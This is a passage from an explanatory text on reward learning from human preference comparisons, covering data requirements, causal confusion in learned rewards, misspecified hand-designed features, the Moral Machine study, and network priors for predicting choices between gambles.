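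Learned features also need more labels because connectivity is defined as a minimum over pairs of candidate rewards. If a network can represent every reward that the linear model can, plus many others, that minimum can only stay the same or fall. The same comparisons may therefore connect the options well for a short list of features but badly for a network. Pukdee and colleagues' bound on the squared error in reward differences is proportional to a measure of how flexible the set of candidate rewards is, divided by connectivity. Learning the features can increase flexibility and reduce connectivity, and both changes raise the bound.

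They tested the role of the margin on 16 artificial items, using a small network as the true reward. In one version they kept the order of the items but spaced their rewards evenly, which widened the smallest gaps. Learners trained on the evenly spaced rewards ranked the items more accurately, though the advantage shrank as the number of comparisons grew. In another test, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high.

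In their test on real data, they held the features fixed, which separates the effect of the comparisons from that of learning features. For each of four public datasets, they fitted a linear reward to 10,000 comparisons, using the internal features of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then tested all four rewards on UltraFeedback, a collection of judgements about general chatbot answers.

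| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the first two datasets despite its smaller margins, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to its higher connectivity. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF concentrate on safety, so they contain fewer comparisons like those in the test. However, the comparison covers only four datasets, and connectivity doesn't explain all the results, since PKU-SafeRLHF scored slightly higher than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity.

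Widening the margin between compared answers can reduce connectivity. Developers often generate N answers to a question and pair the best with the worst or a random one. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that a larger N widens the margins but leaves the middling answers poorly compared. The paper recommends a larger N when labels are scarce and a smaller one when generating answers is the main expense. If a person has to read all N answers to find the best, a larger N also makes each label more work, although choosing the best of eight can convey up to three bits, compared with one bit for choosing between two.

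### Deep rewards trained from scratch in 2017

In an early large-scale test, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained reward networks for Atari games without designed features or pretraining on other data (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017). People watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the one in which better things happened. The system fitted a reward network to their answers while a second network learned to behave in ways that the reward network scored highly. As the behaviour changed, people judged new clips of it.

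On eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a jointed figure walk, training with 700 human comparisons per task worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Simulated labels gave similar results, and with 1,400 of them the system did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this is because the learned reward gave more guidance along the way.

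Each Atari game took 5,500 human comparisons, and the results were more mixed. The system learned substantially in most of the seven games. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than the same algorithm trained on the true score, because people rewarded progress towards passing other cars. In Q*bert, it never learned to beat the first level from human labels.

The researchers also taught behaviours that had no reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, and another robot learned to run on one leg from 800. Driving level with the other cars in Enduro took about 1,300.

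These numbers are far lower than the worst-case theory would suggest. The Atari network received four images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 inputs. Taken literally with β = 2, Luo and colleagues' rate would require 2 to the power 14,114 times as much data to halve the leading term. The network could learn several games from a few thousand labels because almost none of the possible images appear in a game, and the score depends on only a few things in them. Its structure also suited images, with small filters that apply the same calculation across the whole screen.

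The robotics tasks were simpler still. Christiano and colleagues note that all the true rewards were second-degree polynomials of the inputs. A designer who knew this could have listed every input, square and product, and fitted a linear reward. With 20 inputs, that list would have 230 features, so 700 labels would give about three labels per weight. The robotics results are therefore weak evidence that a network can learn complicated features from few labels. The backflip is better evidence because it was unclear how anyone would write a reward for it, but the researchers could only judge the result by eye.

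Christiano and colleagues estimate that they gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work by Akrour and colleagues, who assumed that the reward was linear in hand-coded features. The difference in human time was less than a factor of ten, because people in the earlier work judged whole trajectories instead of short clips. The tasks also differed, since Akrour and colleagues used problems with at most four degrees of freedom or a small number of discrete states. We therefore cannot tell from this comparison how much of the increase came from learning the features.

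The researchers also used each set of labels to teach a single goal that everyone shared, such as winning at Pong. At three to five seconds per answer, 5,500 comparisons took about five hours, which they valued at $36 at the US minimum wage. That is inexpensive for training one system, but five hours of labeling is a lot to ask of every user.

The timing of the questions mattered too. When the researchers collected all the labels at the start of training, the reward network captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and played extremely long rallies. Asking new questions during training let people correct such behaviour once it appeared.

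### High accuracy and bad behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when the labels come from a fixed dataset. "Causal confusion" means that a learner relies on something that merely accompanies what people want. The researchers used simulated tasks with a known true reward, so they could generate any number of correct labels and check the resulting behaviour.

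They first trained a simulated robot on the true reward, then had it act with different amounts of randomness, from none to completely random, to produce a mixture of good and bad trajectories. They used the true reward to label every possible pair, giving datasets of 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons. On these labels they trained a reward network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, then used reinforcement learning to search for behaviour that the network scored highly. They measured the network's accuracy on 1,770 comparisons between trajectories that were not in its training data.

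| Task | Test accuracy, 780 comparisons | Test accuracy, 52,326 comparisons | Success, 780 comparisons | Success, 52,326 comparisons | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 94% | 97% | 4% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 89% | 98% | 6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 87% | 93% | 0% | 1% | 97% |

The networks predicted preferences well but usually produced bad behaviour. In all three tasks, the network trained on the most comparisons gave a higher reward to the bad behaviour than to the behaviour learned from the true reward (45.0 compared with 3.4 in the reaching task). The search for high-scoring behaviour was therefore not the cause.

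In the feeding task, the true reward depended on the distance between spoon and mouth. Nearly all the training trajectories approached from the front, where moving the spoon forward always reduced that distance. The network learned to favour forward movement instead, so the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. A designer who wrote the feature as an absolute distance would have excluded this mistake before collecting any labels. The protection comes from the designed feature rather than from linearity, because a linear reward on the same raw inputs could easily have made the same mistake.

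The reaching robot folded its arm and spun very fast. In the training data, high speed went with slightly higher reward, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. This weight hardly affected predictions on ordinary trajectories, but the search raised the predicted reward by pushing speed far beyond anything in the data. Removing inputs that had no effect on the true reward, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved the behaviour.

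Test accuracy did not reveal these failures because the test trajectories came from the same process as the training trajectories. They contained few spoons behind heads or fast-spinning arms. The search produced options that the test had not covered. Tien and colleagues found that some networks with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. A larger network was closer to the true reward on the training data but further from it on the states the robot went on to visit.

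The largest dataset also contained less information than its size suggests. All 52,326 comparisons came from 324 trajectories, and the labels had no errors, so they amount to a ranking of those trajectories. Specifying one of the 324! possible rankings takes about 2,240 bits, so most of the comparisons repeated what the others implied. The additional comparisons also added no new kinds of trajectory that could have distinguished distance from forward movement.

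This may help explain why Christiano and colleagues did so well on a version of the same reaching task with only 700 labels. They kept collecting labels on clips of their system's current behaviour, so a spinning arm would have appeared and a person could have rejected it. The two studies also differed in their rewards, networks and training methods, so the comparison is only suggestive. Tien and colleagues selected tasks that showed the problem, so their results don't establish how often it occurs elsewhere. On another task, making a simulated cheetah run, the larger datasets gave a reward that roughly agreed with the true one. That reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received directly as an input.

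Later work still treats fixed datasets as a source of the problem. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) relates the problem to the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always to the right during training, so agents could learn to run right instead of collecting the coin.

The itch-scratching task gives the most direct comparison between more labels and a designed feature. A successful scratch required the tool to touch the right place, move far enough from its previous point of contact and not press too hard. The network received all the information needed to work this out, but it still failed after Tien and colleagues added data, enlarged the network and removed irrelevant inputs. Performance rose sharply when they added one feature that recorded whether the robot had just completed a scratch.

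## What happens when the hand-designed list is wrong?

If a designer leaves out a feature the person cares about, the learner still finds the best weights it can for the listed features. It often assigns the missing feature's effect to a listed feature that tends to change with it, and more labels then increase its confidence in the wrong weights. Statisticians call this misspecification, meaning no setting of the model's parameters matches the person's true preferences.

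### A carsick passenger

Suppose a passenger likes speed but gets carsick when a car accelerates hard. Her true reward is

r = 1 × speed − 3 × hard acceleration

The designer's list includes speed but not acceleration. In every comparison, one car is one unit faster than the other. In 80% of comparisons, the faster car's acceleration is also one unit higher, and in the rest the two cars accelerate equally.

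| Comparison | Share | True reward of faster car minus slower car | Chance she picks the faster car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster car accelerates harder | 80% | −2 | 12% |
| Both accelerate equally | 20% | +1 | 73% |
| All comparisons | 100% | | 24.2% |

The learner has no record of acceleration, so it can use only the overall figure of 24.2%. The speed weight that reproduces this figure is log(0.242/0.758), or −1.14. The true weight is +1, so the learner's estimate has the wrong sign.

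| Labels | Typical 95% interval for the speed weight |
|---|---|
| 25 | −2.1 to −0.2 |
| 100 | −1.6 to −0.7 |
| 10,000 | −1.19 to −1.10 |

The interval narrows as the theory of short lists predicts, but around the wrong value. She would most like the car to go fast without accelerating hard, but a car using this reward would drive slowly even when it could do that.

A routine accuracy check might not reveal the problem. The fitted model always predicts that she will pick the slower car, and it is right 76% of the time. Even the true reward would predict only 85% of her choices, because she is somewhat inconsistent. But if an engineer changed the cars so that they all accelerated smoothly, the fitted model's accuracy would drop to 27%.

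The wrong weight also depends on which questions are asked. If the faster car accelerated harder in only half of the comparisons, the fitted weight would be −0.30, and if it did so in fewer than about 38%, the weight would be positive. Active querying wouldn't help, because it chooses questions using only the listed features.

### The error that more labels cannot remove

Transport researchers face the same problem when they predict how people will travel. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis*, split a model's excess error, meaning its error beyond that of the true model, into two parts:

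excess error = (error of the fitted model − error of the best model of the same kind) + (error of the best model of the same kind − error of the true model)

The first bracket is the estimation error, which shrinks as the learner collects more labels. The second is the approximation error, which stays the same however many labels there are. For the carsick passenger, the best model that uses only speed is right 76% of the time and the true reward is right 85% of the time, so the approximation error is 9 percentage points.

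A calculation with invented numbers shows how the two parts determine which approach is better. Suppose a designed list of four features misses something and has an excess error of 0.05 + 4/n after n labels, while a network that learns its features has an excess error of 200/n, both in the same arbitrary units.

| Labels | Designed list | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.090 | 2.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.054 | 0.200 |
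| 3,920 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| 10,000 | 0.050 | 0.020 |
| 100,000 | 0.050 | 0.002 |

The errors are equal when 0.05 + 4/n = 200/n, which gives n = 196/0.05 = 3,920. Beyond about 3,900 labels, the learned features have the lower error. The designed list's error is already 0.054 at 1,000 labels and can't fall below 0.05, so more labels barely improve it.

The crossover depends heavily on the quality of the list. If the list's permanent error is 0.2, the network becomes more accurate after 980 labels. If the error is 0.01, the network needs 19,600 labels, and if the list is complete, the network never catches up. The length of the list matters much less. Adding six useless features to the original four would change 4/n to 10/n and move the crossover only from 3,920 labels to 3,800. In this example, an extra feature is worth including if it reduces the permanent error by more than 1/n. With 100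 labels that threshold is 0.01, so a designer should include a doubtful feature that might remove an error of 0.05.

The figure for the network is optimistic because it treats the network as if it had 200 known features and assumes that its inputs contain everything the person cares about. If the network's error instead fell as 20/√n, which gives the same error at 100 labels, the crossover would come at about 160,000 labels.

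Wang and colleagues measured both kinds of error in simulations, where they knew the true reward. They fitted a linear model and a five-layer network to between 100 and a million choices, with 20 or 50 inputs. When the true reward was linear, the linear model did slightly better, and the network came close to the lowest possible error at about 10,000 choices. When the true reward also included the square of each input, the linear model stopped improving at about 1,000 choices, while the network kept improving until it had between 100,000 and a million. But the network was already more accurate at fairly small sample sizes, because the linear model's permanent error was so large.

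The researchers then made the reward more complicated and removed 5 of the 20 inputs, or 20 of the 50. The network still beat the linear model, but its error also levelled off above the minimum because it could not recover the missing inputs.

A learned model can also overtake a hand-designed one on data from real people. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, studied about 15 million answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asks whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Their designed model gave a value to each type of character, such as a girl, a doctor or a dog, with penalties for swerving and for crossing the road illegally. It had 22 parameters, did very well on small samples and barely improved with more data. A neural network with more than 3,000 parameters did badly on small samples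 but overtook the designed model as the data grew. Even then, the network predicted only slightly more of the choices, 76.8% compared with 75.6%.

### One learned feature beside four designed ones

A designer who suspects that a list is incomplete can keep it and train a network to supply what is missing. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* tested this idea in 2021 with the four driving features described earlier. The reward became

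r(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + w₃φ₃(x) + w₄φ₄(x) + w₅φ_θ(x)

where φ_θ is a single feature computed by a small network. The network's inputs were the car's position across the road, its distance from the other car, its heading and its speed. It had one hidden layer of 100 units, or about 600 parameters in all.

The researchers trained separate networks for each of the 15 drivers. They used the first 70 of each driver's 100 actively chosen questions for training and the other 30 for validation, to choose among the trained networks. All drivers answered the same 75 test questions. Training started from the weights on the designed features already learned from the active questions, so each network mainly had to capture what those features missed.

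The extra feature improved test accuracy for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The exception was user 3, whose choices the designed features already predicted better than anyone else's. The drivers who gained most were those whose choices the designed features predicted poorly, as one would expect if the list was missing something they cared about. A 2% gain is only one or two of the 75 questions and could easily be luck for a single driver, but luck is unlikely to explain improvements for 14 drivers out of 15.

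The learned feature also made the cars' behaviour more specific to each driver. With the designed features alone, the best trajectory was almost identical for every driver except one, who had often chosen cars that drove backwards. With the learned feature, the trajectories varied between drivers, and all except user 3's stayed on the road and avoided collisions. Adding more than one learned feature did not significantly improve the results.

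For user 1, the network's feature was highest when the car drove straight ahead, just to the left of the other vehicle. Its value was the same whether the other vehicle was in front or behind, because the researchers had given the network only the distance between the two. When they added an input for whether the gap was growing or shrinking, the feature showed that this driver preferred to be in front of the other vehicle.

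The way the researchers selected the networks makes the method look more reliable than a single training run would be. They trained 40 networks for each driver from different random starting points, kept the 5 that did best on the 30 validation answers, and reported the average test accuracy of those 5. They didn't use the test answers to select networks, so the reported accuracy is a fair measure of the whole procedure, but it doesn't show how the other 35 networks would have done. Thirty answers are also few for choosing between networks, since the measured accuracy of a network that is right 80% of the time would typically be off by about 7 percentage points.

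The choice of questions is a more serious limitation, because every trajectory that the drivers saw, in training and in the test, was the best one for some set of weights on the four designed features. A driver who disliked hard braking would seldom have seen two cars that differed mainly in how they braked. The learned feature might have helped more with questions designed to reveal what the list was missing. The test also doesn't measure how well the learned feature would predict choices between other kinds of trajectory. The researchers suggest learning features during the questioning, and warn that a reward with no designed features might be "too data-hungry".

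### How a system can notice that something is missing

A learner that considers only which weights are best will always find an answer. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, had a robot also estimate whether any of the weights explained the person's behaviour well. They added a number β to the usual choice rule. For a comparison, the rule becomes

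P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w·Δφ))

with w fixed at length 1. When β is 0, the person chooses at random with respect to the listed features, and when β is very large, she almost always picks the option with the higher reward. Most methods fix β in advance. Here the robot estimates β together with w. If some set of weights makes the person's behaviour look sensible, the robot finds a high β for those weights. If β is low for every possible w, the list probably lacks something.

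To test this, the researchers asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's list had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people tried to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the correct weights with a high β. When they tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, the robot had no feature for distance from the person, so it spread its belief across all the weights and gave the lowest values of β the highest probability.

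A robot that detects a missing feature can stop and ask for clarification, or ignore the person's input and carry on. In a 2022 paper on teaching robots new features, Bobu and colleagues have the robot ask the person to teach it the missing feature.

The researchers also needed a faster method for corrections, where a person pushes the arm while it is moving. The robot works out how the push changed the listed features and then finds the smallest push that would have produced the same change. It estimates

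β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

where u is the person's push, u* is the smallest equivalent push, k is the number of joint forces in a push and λ is the assumed cost of effort. If someone twists the cup upright and happens to lower it slightly, a much gentler push straight down would have lowered it by the same amount. The difference in the denominator is then large and β̂ is low, so the robot hardly changes its weight on distance from the table.

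Twelve other people tried this in a user study. On some tasks they corrected a feature that was on the robot's list, and on others a feature that was not. The robot that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the desired movement than one that learned from every push when the feature was missing, but there was no significant difference when it was on the list. Participants also noticed fewer unwanted changes with the robot that estimated β. They did not rate it as better at completing the task, which makes sense because ignoring a correction doesn't teach the robot what the person wanted.

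### What the test cannot separate

The test can miss a gap in the list when a listed feature happens to explain the person's behaviour. In another version of the coffee task, people again tried to protect their bodies but started from a different position, and some movements also kept the cup well away from the laptop. From one such movement, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other people took the shortest path around their bodies and ignored the laptop, and including their demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence. Varied demonstrations therefore help, while more of the first kind would have increased the robot's confidence in the wrong inference.

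The carsick passenger would be hard to detect for the same reason. With speed as the only feature, the learner would estimate w = −1 and β = 1.14, which describes a moderately consistent person who dislikes speed.

The test can also wrongly suggest that a relevant feature is missing from the list. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it in a natural, gradual movement. The designer had defined the feature as the total distance from the table along the whole path, so the best-scoring movement lowered the cup to the table at once. A single demonstration looked like a poor attempt, even though the list included the relevant feature. With all 12 demonstrations, the robot identified the right weights.

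A low β can also mean that the person is inconsistent. Asking the same question twice would help tell the two apart, because a noisy person changes their answer more often than someone with a strong hidden preference. If the carsick passenger answered each time without relying on her earlier answer, she would agree with herself about 75% of the time. The speed-only model predicts 63%, so the gap would suggest that the model is missing something, but it wouldn't identify what. The method would need dozens of repeated questions, and people who remembered their earlier answers would look more consistent than they are.

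The list may also be complete but the learner may have the wrong model of how people choose. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish this from a missing feature. In simulations that included a driving task, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a person walks to a nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a better one farther away. A learner that assumes she considered both infers that the distant reward can't be much better.

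The learner can also be wrong about which options the person had. If a shopper buys peanuts because everything else has sold out, a robot that assumes the shelves were full will overestimate how much she likes peanuts. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that in the most extreme case, such a mistake makes the robot update strongly towards the opposite of the true reward.

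Replacing the list with a network makes gaps harder to detect, because a flexible model can nearly always fit some reward to the behaviour. Bobu and colleagues note that detecting gaps then takes many more demonstrations, and more varied ones. The fitted reward may also be spurious, as when Tien and colleagues' feeding robot learned to favour forward movement.

### The value of a list that people can read

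A designed list makes some mistakes easier to correct because people can read it. If a car displayed a message that it was driving slowly because its passenger disliked speed, she could object that she likes speed but acceleration makes her ill. The designer could then add a feature for acceleration and fit the weights again. A passenger shown the 600 parameters of a small network couldn't identify the mistake by reading them.

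In the Moral Machine study, Agrawal and colleagues looked for what a readable list was missing by finding dilemmas where the designed model's predictions differed most from a network's. In one of them, the car could stay on course and kill a person who was crossing illegally, or swerve and kill an animal. The designed model predicted that about 70% of people would let the car hit the person. The network predicted 27%, and the actual figure was 30%. The designed model had added the penalty for swerving to the penalty for crossing illegally, and together they outweighed the difference in value between a person and an animal. The researchers added a rule that favours humans whenever the choice is between humans and animals.

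The researchers compared the model with the network because the model's largest disagreements with the raw data were often noise. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 participants apparently chose to kill four people instead of a dog and three cats, but in 44 similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% chose to kill the people. A designer who tried to explain the odd result would have added a feature that matched nothing in people's preferences.

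After four rounds of additions, the designed model's accuracy had risen from 75.6% to 76.8%, the same as the network's. One addition treated criminals differently from other people, because the rule favouring humans over animals had made the model's predictions about criminals worse. In a new experiment, participants chose to save criminals over dogs between 11% and 28% less often than they chose to save other people over dogs. Finding features this way took millions of answers to train the network, far more than any single user could give. But once someone has found a missing feature, other designers can add it to their lists and fit its weight with few labels.

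The revised list also distinguished people of high social status from those of low status, and fit people from fat people. Anyone who reads the list can argue that a self-driving car should ignore both distinctions, whatever participants preferred. The original network could apparently learn these distinctions from the data, since adding them as inputs made almost no difference when data was plentiful. But the network has no entry for social status that a critic could ask the designer to remove.

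## How much data did networks need to match designed features in predicting choices between gambles?

In psychologists' studies of choices between gambles, a network that received only the payoffs and probabilities needed about 10,000 pairs of gambles to roughly match a model with designed features. With 90 pairs, the network predicted people's choices very badly, while the model with designed features did well. But when researchers first pretrained a network on the predictions of a psychological theory, it did better with the same 90 pairs than the models with designed features.

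Gambles are a useful test case because researchers have tried raw inputs, designed features and pretraining on the same choices. Unlike the earlier examples, most of these studies predict what share of a group will pick each gamble, so a single data point averages many people's preference labels.

### The task, and a theory that supplies features

The first data sets come from two choice prediction competitions, held in 2015 and 2018. The organisers published some problems along with people's choices, and entrants predicted the choices in the rest. Each problem offered two gambles, and participants chose between them 25 times, in five blocks of five. From the second block on, they saw what both gambles had paid. Some problems did not give the probabilities.

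For each data point, a model receives 11 numbers that describe the two gambles and one that gives the block. It predicts the share of people who choose gamble A, and its score is the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted and actual shares.

The designed features come from BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), a psychological model that served as the organisers' baseline. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, summarize it in one line. A person picks A when

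[BEV_A − BEV_B] + [ST_A − ST_B] + e > 0

BEV is the person's best estimate of a gamble's expected value, the sum of each payoff times its probability. ST is the value the gamble gets from "sampling tools", which are imagined draws from it, and e is random error. The tools represent four tendencies: expecting the worst outcome, treating all outcomes as equally likely, caring mainly about whether a payoff is a gain or a loss, and avoiding the gamble more likely to cause immediate regret.

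Suppose A pays $3 for certain, while B pays $4 with a probability of 80% and otherwise nothing.

| Measurement | A | B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | $3.00 | $3.20 | B |
| Worst outcome | $3 | $0 | A |
| Average if all outcomes were equally likely | $3 | $2 | A |
| Chance of a gain | 100% | 80% | A |
| Chance of paying more than the other gamble | 20% | 80% | B |

The raw inputs don't include any of these measurements. A network that receives the numbers 3, 4 and 0.8 has to learn from people's choices that it should multiply a payoff by its probability and that people look at the worst outcome. The measurements conflict in this example, so a model also has to learn how much weight to give each one.

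Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, describe how the developers of an earlier model turned BEAST into features. They broke it down into six mechanisms and wrote 13 features to represent them. An algorithm could then learn from the data how to combine the features. The developers also gave the algorithm BEAST's prediction as an input.

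### Results with 90 training problems

Bourgin and colleagues compiled the results for the 2015 competition. The random forest in the table averages the predictions of many decision trees. The last column is the square root of the error, which gives the typical miss in percentage points.

| Model | Test error × 100 | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Network on raw inputs | 7.39 | 27 points |
| Random forest on raw inputs | 6.13 | 25 points |
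| Network on designed features | 1.81 | 13 points |
| BEAST alone | 0.99 | 10 points |
| Random forest on designed features | 0.87 | 9 points |
| Ensemble that also uses BEAST's prediction | 0.70 | 8 points |
| Network pretrained on BEAST | 0.53 | 7 points |

If the true shares were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, a model that always answered 50% would have an error of 8.3. The network trained on raw inputs had therefore learned very little. Designed features cut its error by a factor of four and the random forest's by a factor of seven.

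Even with designed features, the network did worse than BEAST alone. The features supplied the measurements, but the network had to learn from 90 problems how to combine them, while BEAST already includes a rule for this. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, attribute the success of psychological models in 2015 to the trade-off between bias and variance, which is the trade-off between approximation error and estimation error described earlier.

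The sources disagree about how many problems the tests contained. Bourgin and colleagues give 30 test problems for the 2015 competition, but Plonsky and colleagues count 150 problems in total, and Ho and Griffiths report that 90 of those came with people's choices, which leaves 60 for the test. For 2018, Plonsky and colleagues give 210 training problems and 60 test problems, while Bourgin and colleagues give 90 test problems. When Bourgin and colleagues later drew random samples of 210 problems from a much larger dataset, BEAST's error varied a good deal from sample to sample. Because the competition tests were small, luck could easily explain a gap such as 0.87 against 0.99, though not one as large as 7.39 against 0.87.

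The comparison between 7.39 and 0.53 also mixes the effect of pretraining with the effect of tuning. The figures for raw inputs come from earlier work with standard algorithms, whereas Bourgin and colleagues tried about 20,000 settings for their network. They also worked after the organisers had published the test answers, and they warn that public test sets tend to become unofficial tuning sets. Still, later researchers who retrained these networks confirmed that 90 problems alone are too few, since the networks fitted the training problems but failed on everything else.

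### When the theory is a poor one

In the 2018 competition, entrants had more than twice as many training problems. Twenty teams submitted models, and the only one that used no psychological theory came 16th. Bourgin, Peterson and three others submitted the winning model, which applied gradient boosting (an algorithm that adds decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it) to the designed features and BEAST's prediction.

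Plonsky and colleagues express accuracy as an equivalent number of observations. A score of 24 means that the model predicts the next person's choice about as well as the average choice of 24 other people does. The winner scored 23.7 and the submission without theory scored 15.2. A purely psychological model based on BEAST came second with 22.7, which was not significantly worse than the winner, so machine learning added little to a good theory with a dataset of this size.

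After the competition, Plonsky and colleagues retrained the winner and the baseline model without some of their inputs. Accuracy fell when they removed the 13 features and also when they removed BEAST's prediction. They then replaced BEAST with better-known theories, using only the 182 training problems and 48 test problems that had stated probabilities and no feedback.

| Theory whose prediction served as a feature | Error × 100, theory alone | Error × 100, in a random forest |
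|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Cumulative prospect theory, with random error | 1.98 | 1.90 |
| Decision by sampling | 4.34 | 3.11 |
| Priority heuristic | 23.78 | 3.75 |

Prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of risky choice, holds that people weigh losses more heavily than gains and distort probabilities. Using it as a feature left twice as much error as using BEAST. The random forest corrected much of the worst theory's error but never made it as accurate as a good theory. The comparison slightly favours BEAST because its developers also fitted it to problems with feedback or hidden probabilities.

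### Turning a theory into a prior

Designed features require someone to break a theory into parts, and Bourgin and colleagues point out that there may be several ways to do so. They avoided this step by using a cognitive model, a theory precise enough to predict choices, to set a network's starting point before it saw any human data. They call this a cognitive model prior.

1. They generated about 100,000 new problems by the same procedure that had produced the 2015 problems. They removed duplicates, problems that had appeared in the competition and trivial ones, such as two identical gambles.
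2. They ran BEAST on every problem and recorded the share of people it predicted would choose each gamble.
3. They trained a network to reproduce those predictions from the 12 raw numbers. It had three hidden layers, of 200, 275 and 100 units, and most of the possible connections between units were missing, which left fewer than 10,000 parameters.
4. They continued training on the human choices, with a learning rate of 0.000001.

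The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, was a thousand times smaller for fine-tuning than the 0.001 reported for the network's main training. Large steps would have let the 90 fine-tuning problems overwrite what the network had learned from 100,000. The small steps kept the network close to BEAST, so its predictions changed only where the human data consistently favored a change in one direction.

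A network that starts from random parameters has to learn everything about how people choose from human data, while one pretrained on BEAST's predictions only has to learn how people's choices differ from them, which is much less. BEAST's mistakes also do less harm than they would in a fixed model, because the pretrained network can depart from BEAST's predictions as it trains on more human choices.

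The method gave the lowest error in both competitions. In the 2018 competition, the pretrained network's error was 0.48, compared with 0.57 for the winning entry and 0.70 for that year's version of BEAST. The 100,000 synthetic labels took only computing time to produce. However, BEAST rests on decades of experiments, so the prior relied on earlier researchers' work in place of more data from new participants. Few kinds of preference have a theory this good. Bourgin and colleagues did not test whether a simpler theory, such as prospect theory, would also have worked as a prior.

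This prior describes how people in general choose between gambles. A later section covers a different kind of prior, over the weights of one individual.

### The data curve on choices13k

To find out how long the advantage lasts, Bourgin and colleagues collected a much larger dataset called choices13k. It contains 242,879 judgements on 13,006 problems, with an average of 16 people per problem. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each earned $0.75, plus a possible bonus, for working through 20 problems.

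The researchers set aside 20% of the problems for testing and trained networks on different shares of the rest, with and without the prior.

| Share of training set | Problems (about) | Error without prior | Error with prior | Advantage of prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.039 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 4% | 400 | 0.020 | 0.0138 | 0.006 |
| 25% | 2,600 | | | 0.0009 |
| 50% | 5,200 | | | 0.0003 |
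| 75% | 7,800 | | | 0.0002 |
| 100% | 10,400 | 0.00947 | 0.00945 | 0.00002 |

With about 100 problems, the prior more than halved the error. The pretrained network did better with 100 problems than the network without the prior did with 400, so the prior made up for more than 300 problems, each answered by about 16 people. By 2,600 problems, the advantage had shrunk to a twenty-fifth of its original size, and on the full set it had almost disappeared. By then, the network could learn from people's choices most of what it would have learned from BEAST.

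A prior therefore matters most for small datasets, which nearly all earlier experiments had. Bourgin and colleagues note that cognitive models are typically based on hundreds of data points or fewer. With 10,000 problems, the only drawback of skipping the prior would be longer training, since the pretrained network converged faster.

Some of the remaining error is noise that no model could predict. Suppose half of all people prefer A and each person always repeats the same choice. The share choosing A in a sample of 16 people will typically differ from 50% by 12.5 percentage points, which gives a squared error of 0.016. If each person instead makes five independent choices, the squared error falls to 0.003. Errors on choices13k are therefore not comparable with errors from the competitions, and a curve that levels off near 0.0095 may be closer to the best possible prediction than it appears.

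### When did the network catch up?

The amount of data a network needed depended on the model it was compared with. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (2024) reports an error of about 0.025 on choices13k for BEAST with its original settings. The network without a prior had a higher error than this with 100 problems and a lower one with 400, so a few hundred problems were enough to outperform BEAST. But the comparison put BEAST at a disadvantage, because its developers had fitted it to people in laboratories, and the online participants behaved differently.

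A random forest trained on choices13k with the designed features was much harder to beat. Its test error was 0.0103 with the full training set. Bourgin and colleagues' best random forest without those features reached 0.0141, so the features still reduced the error by about a quarter, even with 10,000 problems to train on. Their ordinary network on raw inputs also reached 0.0103, and the version with missing connections reached 0.0091.

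The 2024 paper's results are less favourable to raw inputs. Its researchers trained Bourgin and colleagues' network on choices13k and got an error of 0.0130 without the prior and 0.0100 with it. The two groups used different splits of the data and may have trained for different lengths of time. With this much data, the comparison between a network on raw inputs and designed features evidently depends on the details of training.

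Linear regression on the raw payoffs and probabilities predicted poorly however much data it had, because a weighted sum cannot multiply a payoff by its probability. Trained on the full training set, it had an error of 0.040, about the same as the network that started untrained had after 100 problems.

### Learning only the curves

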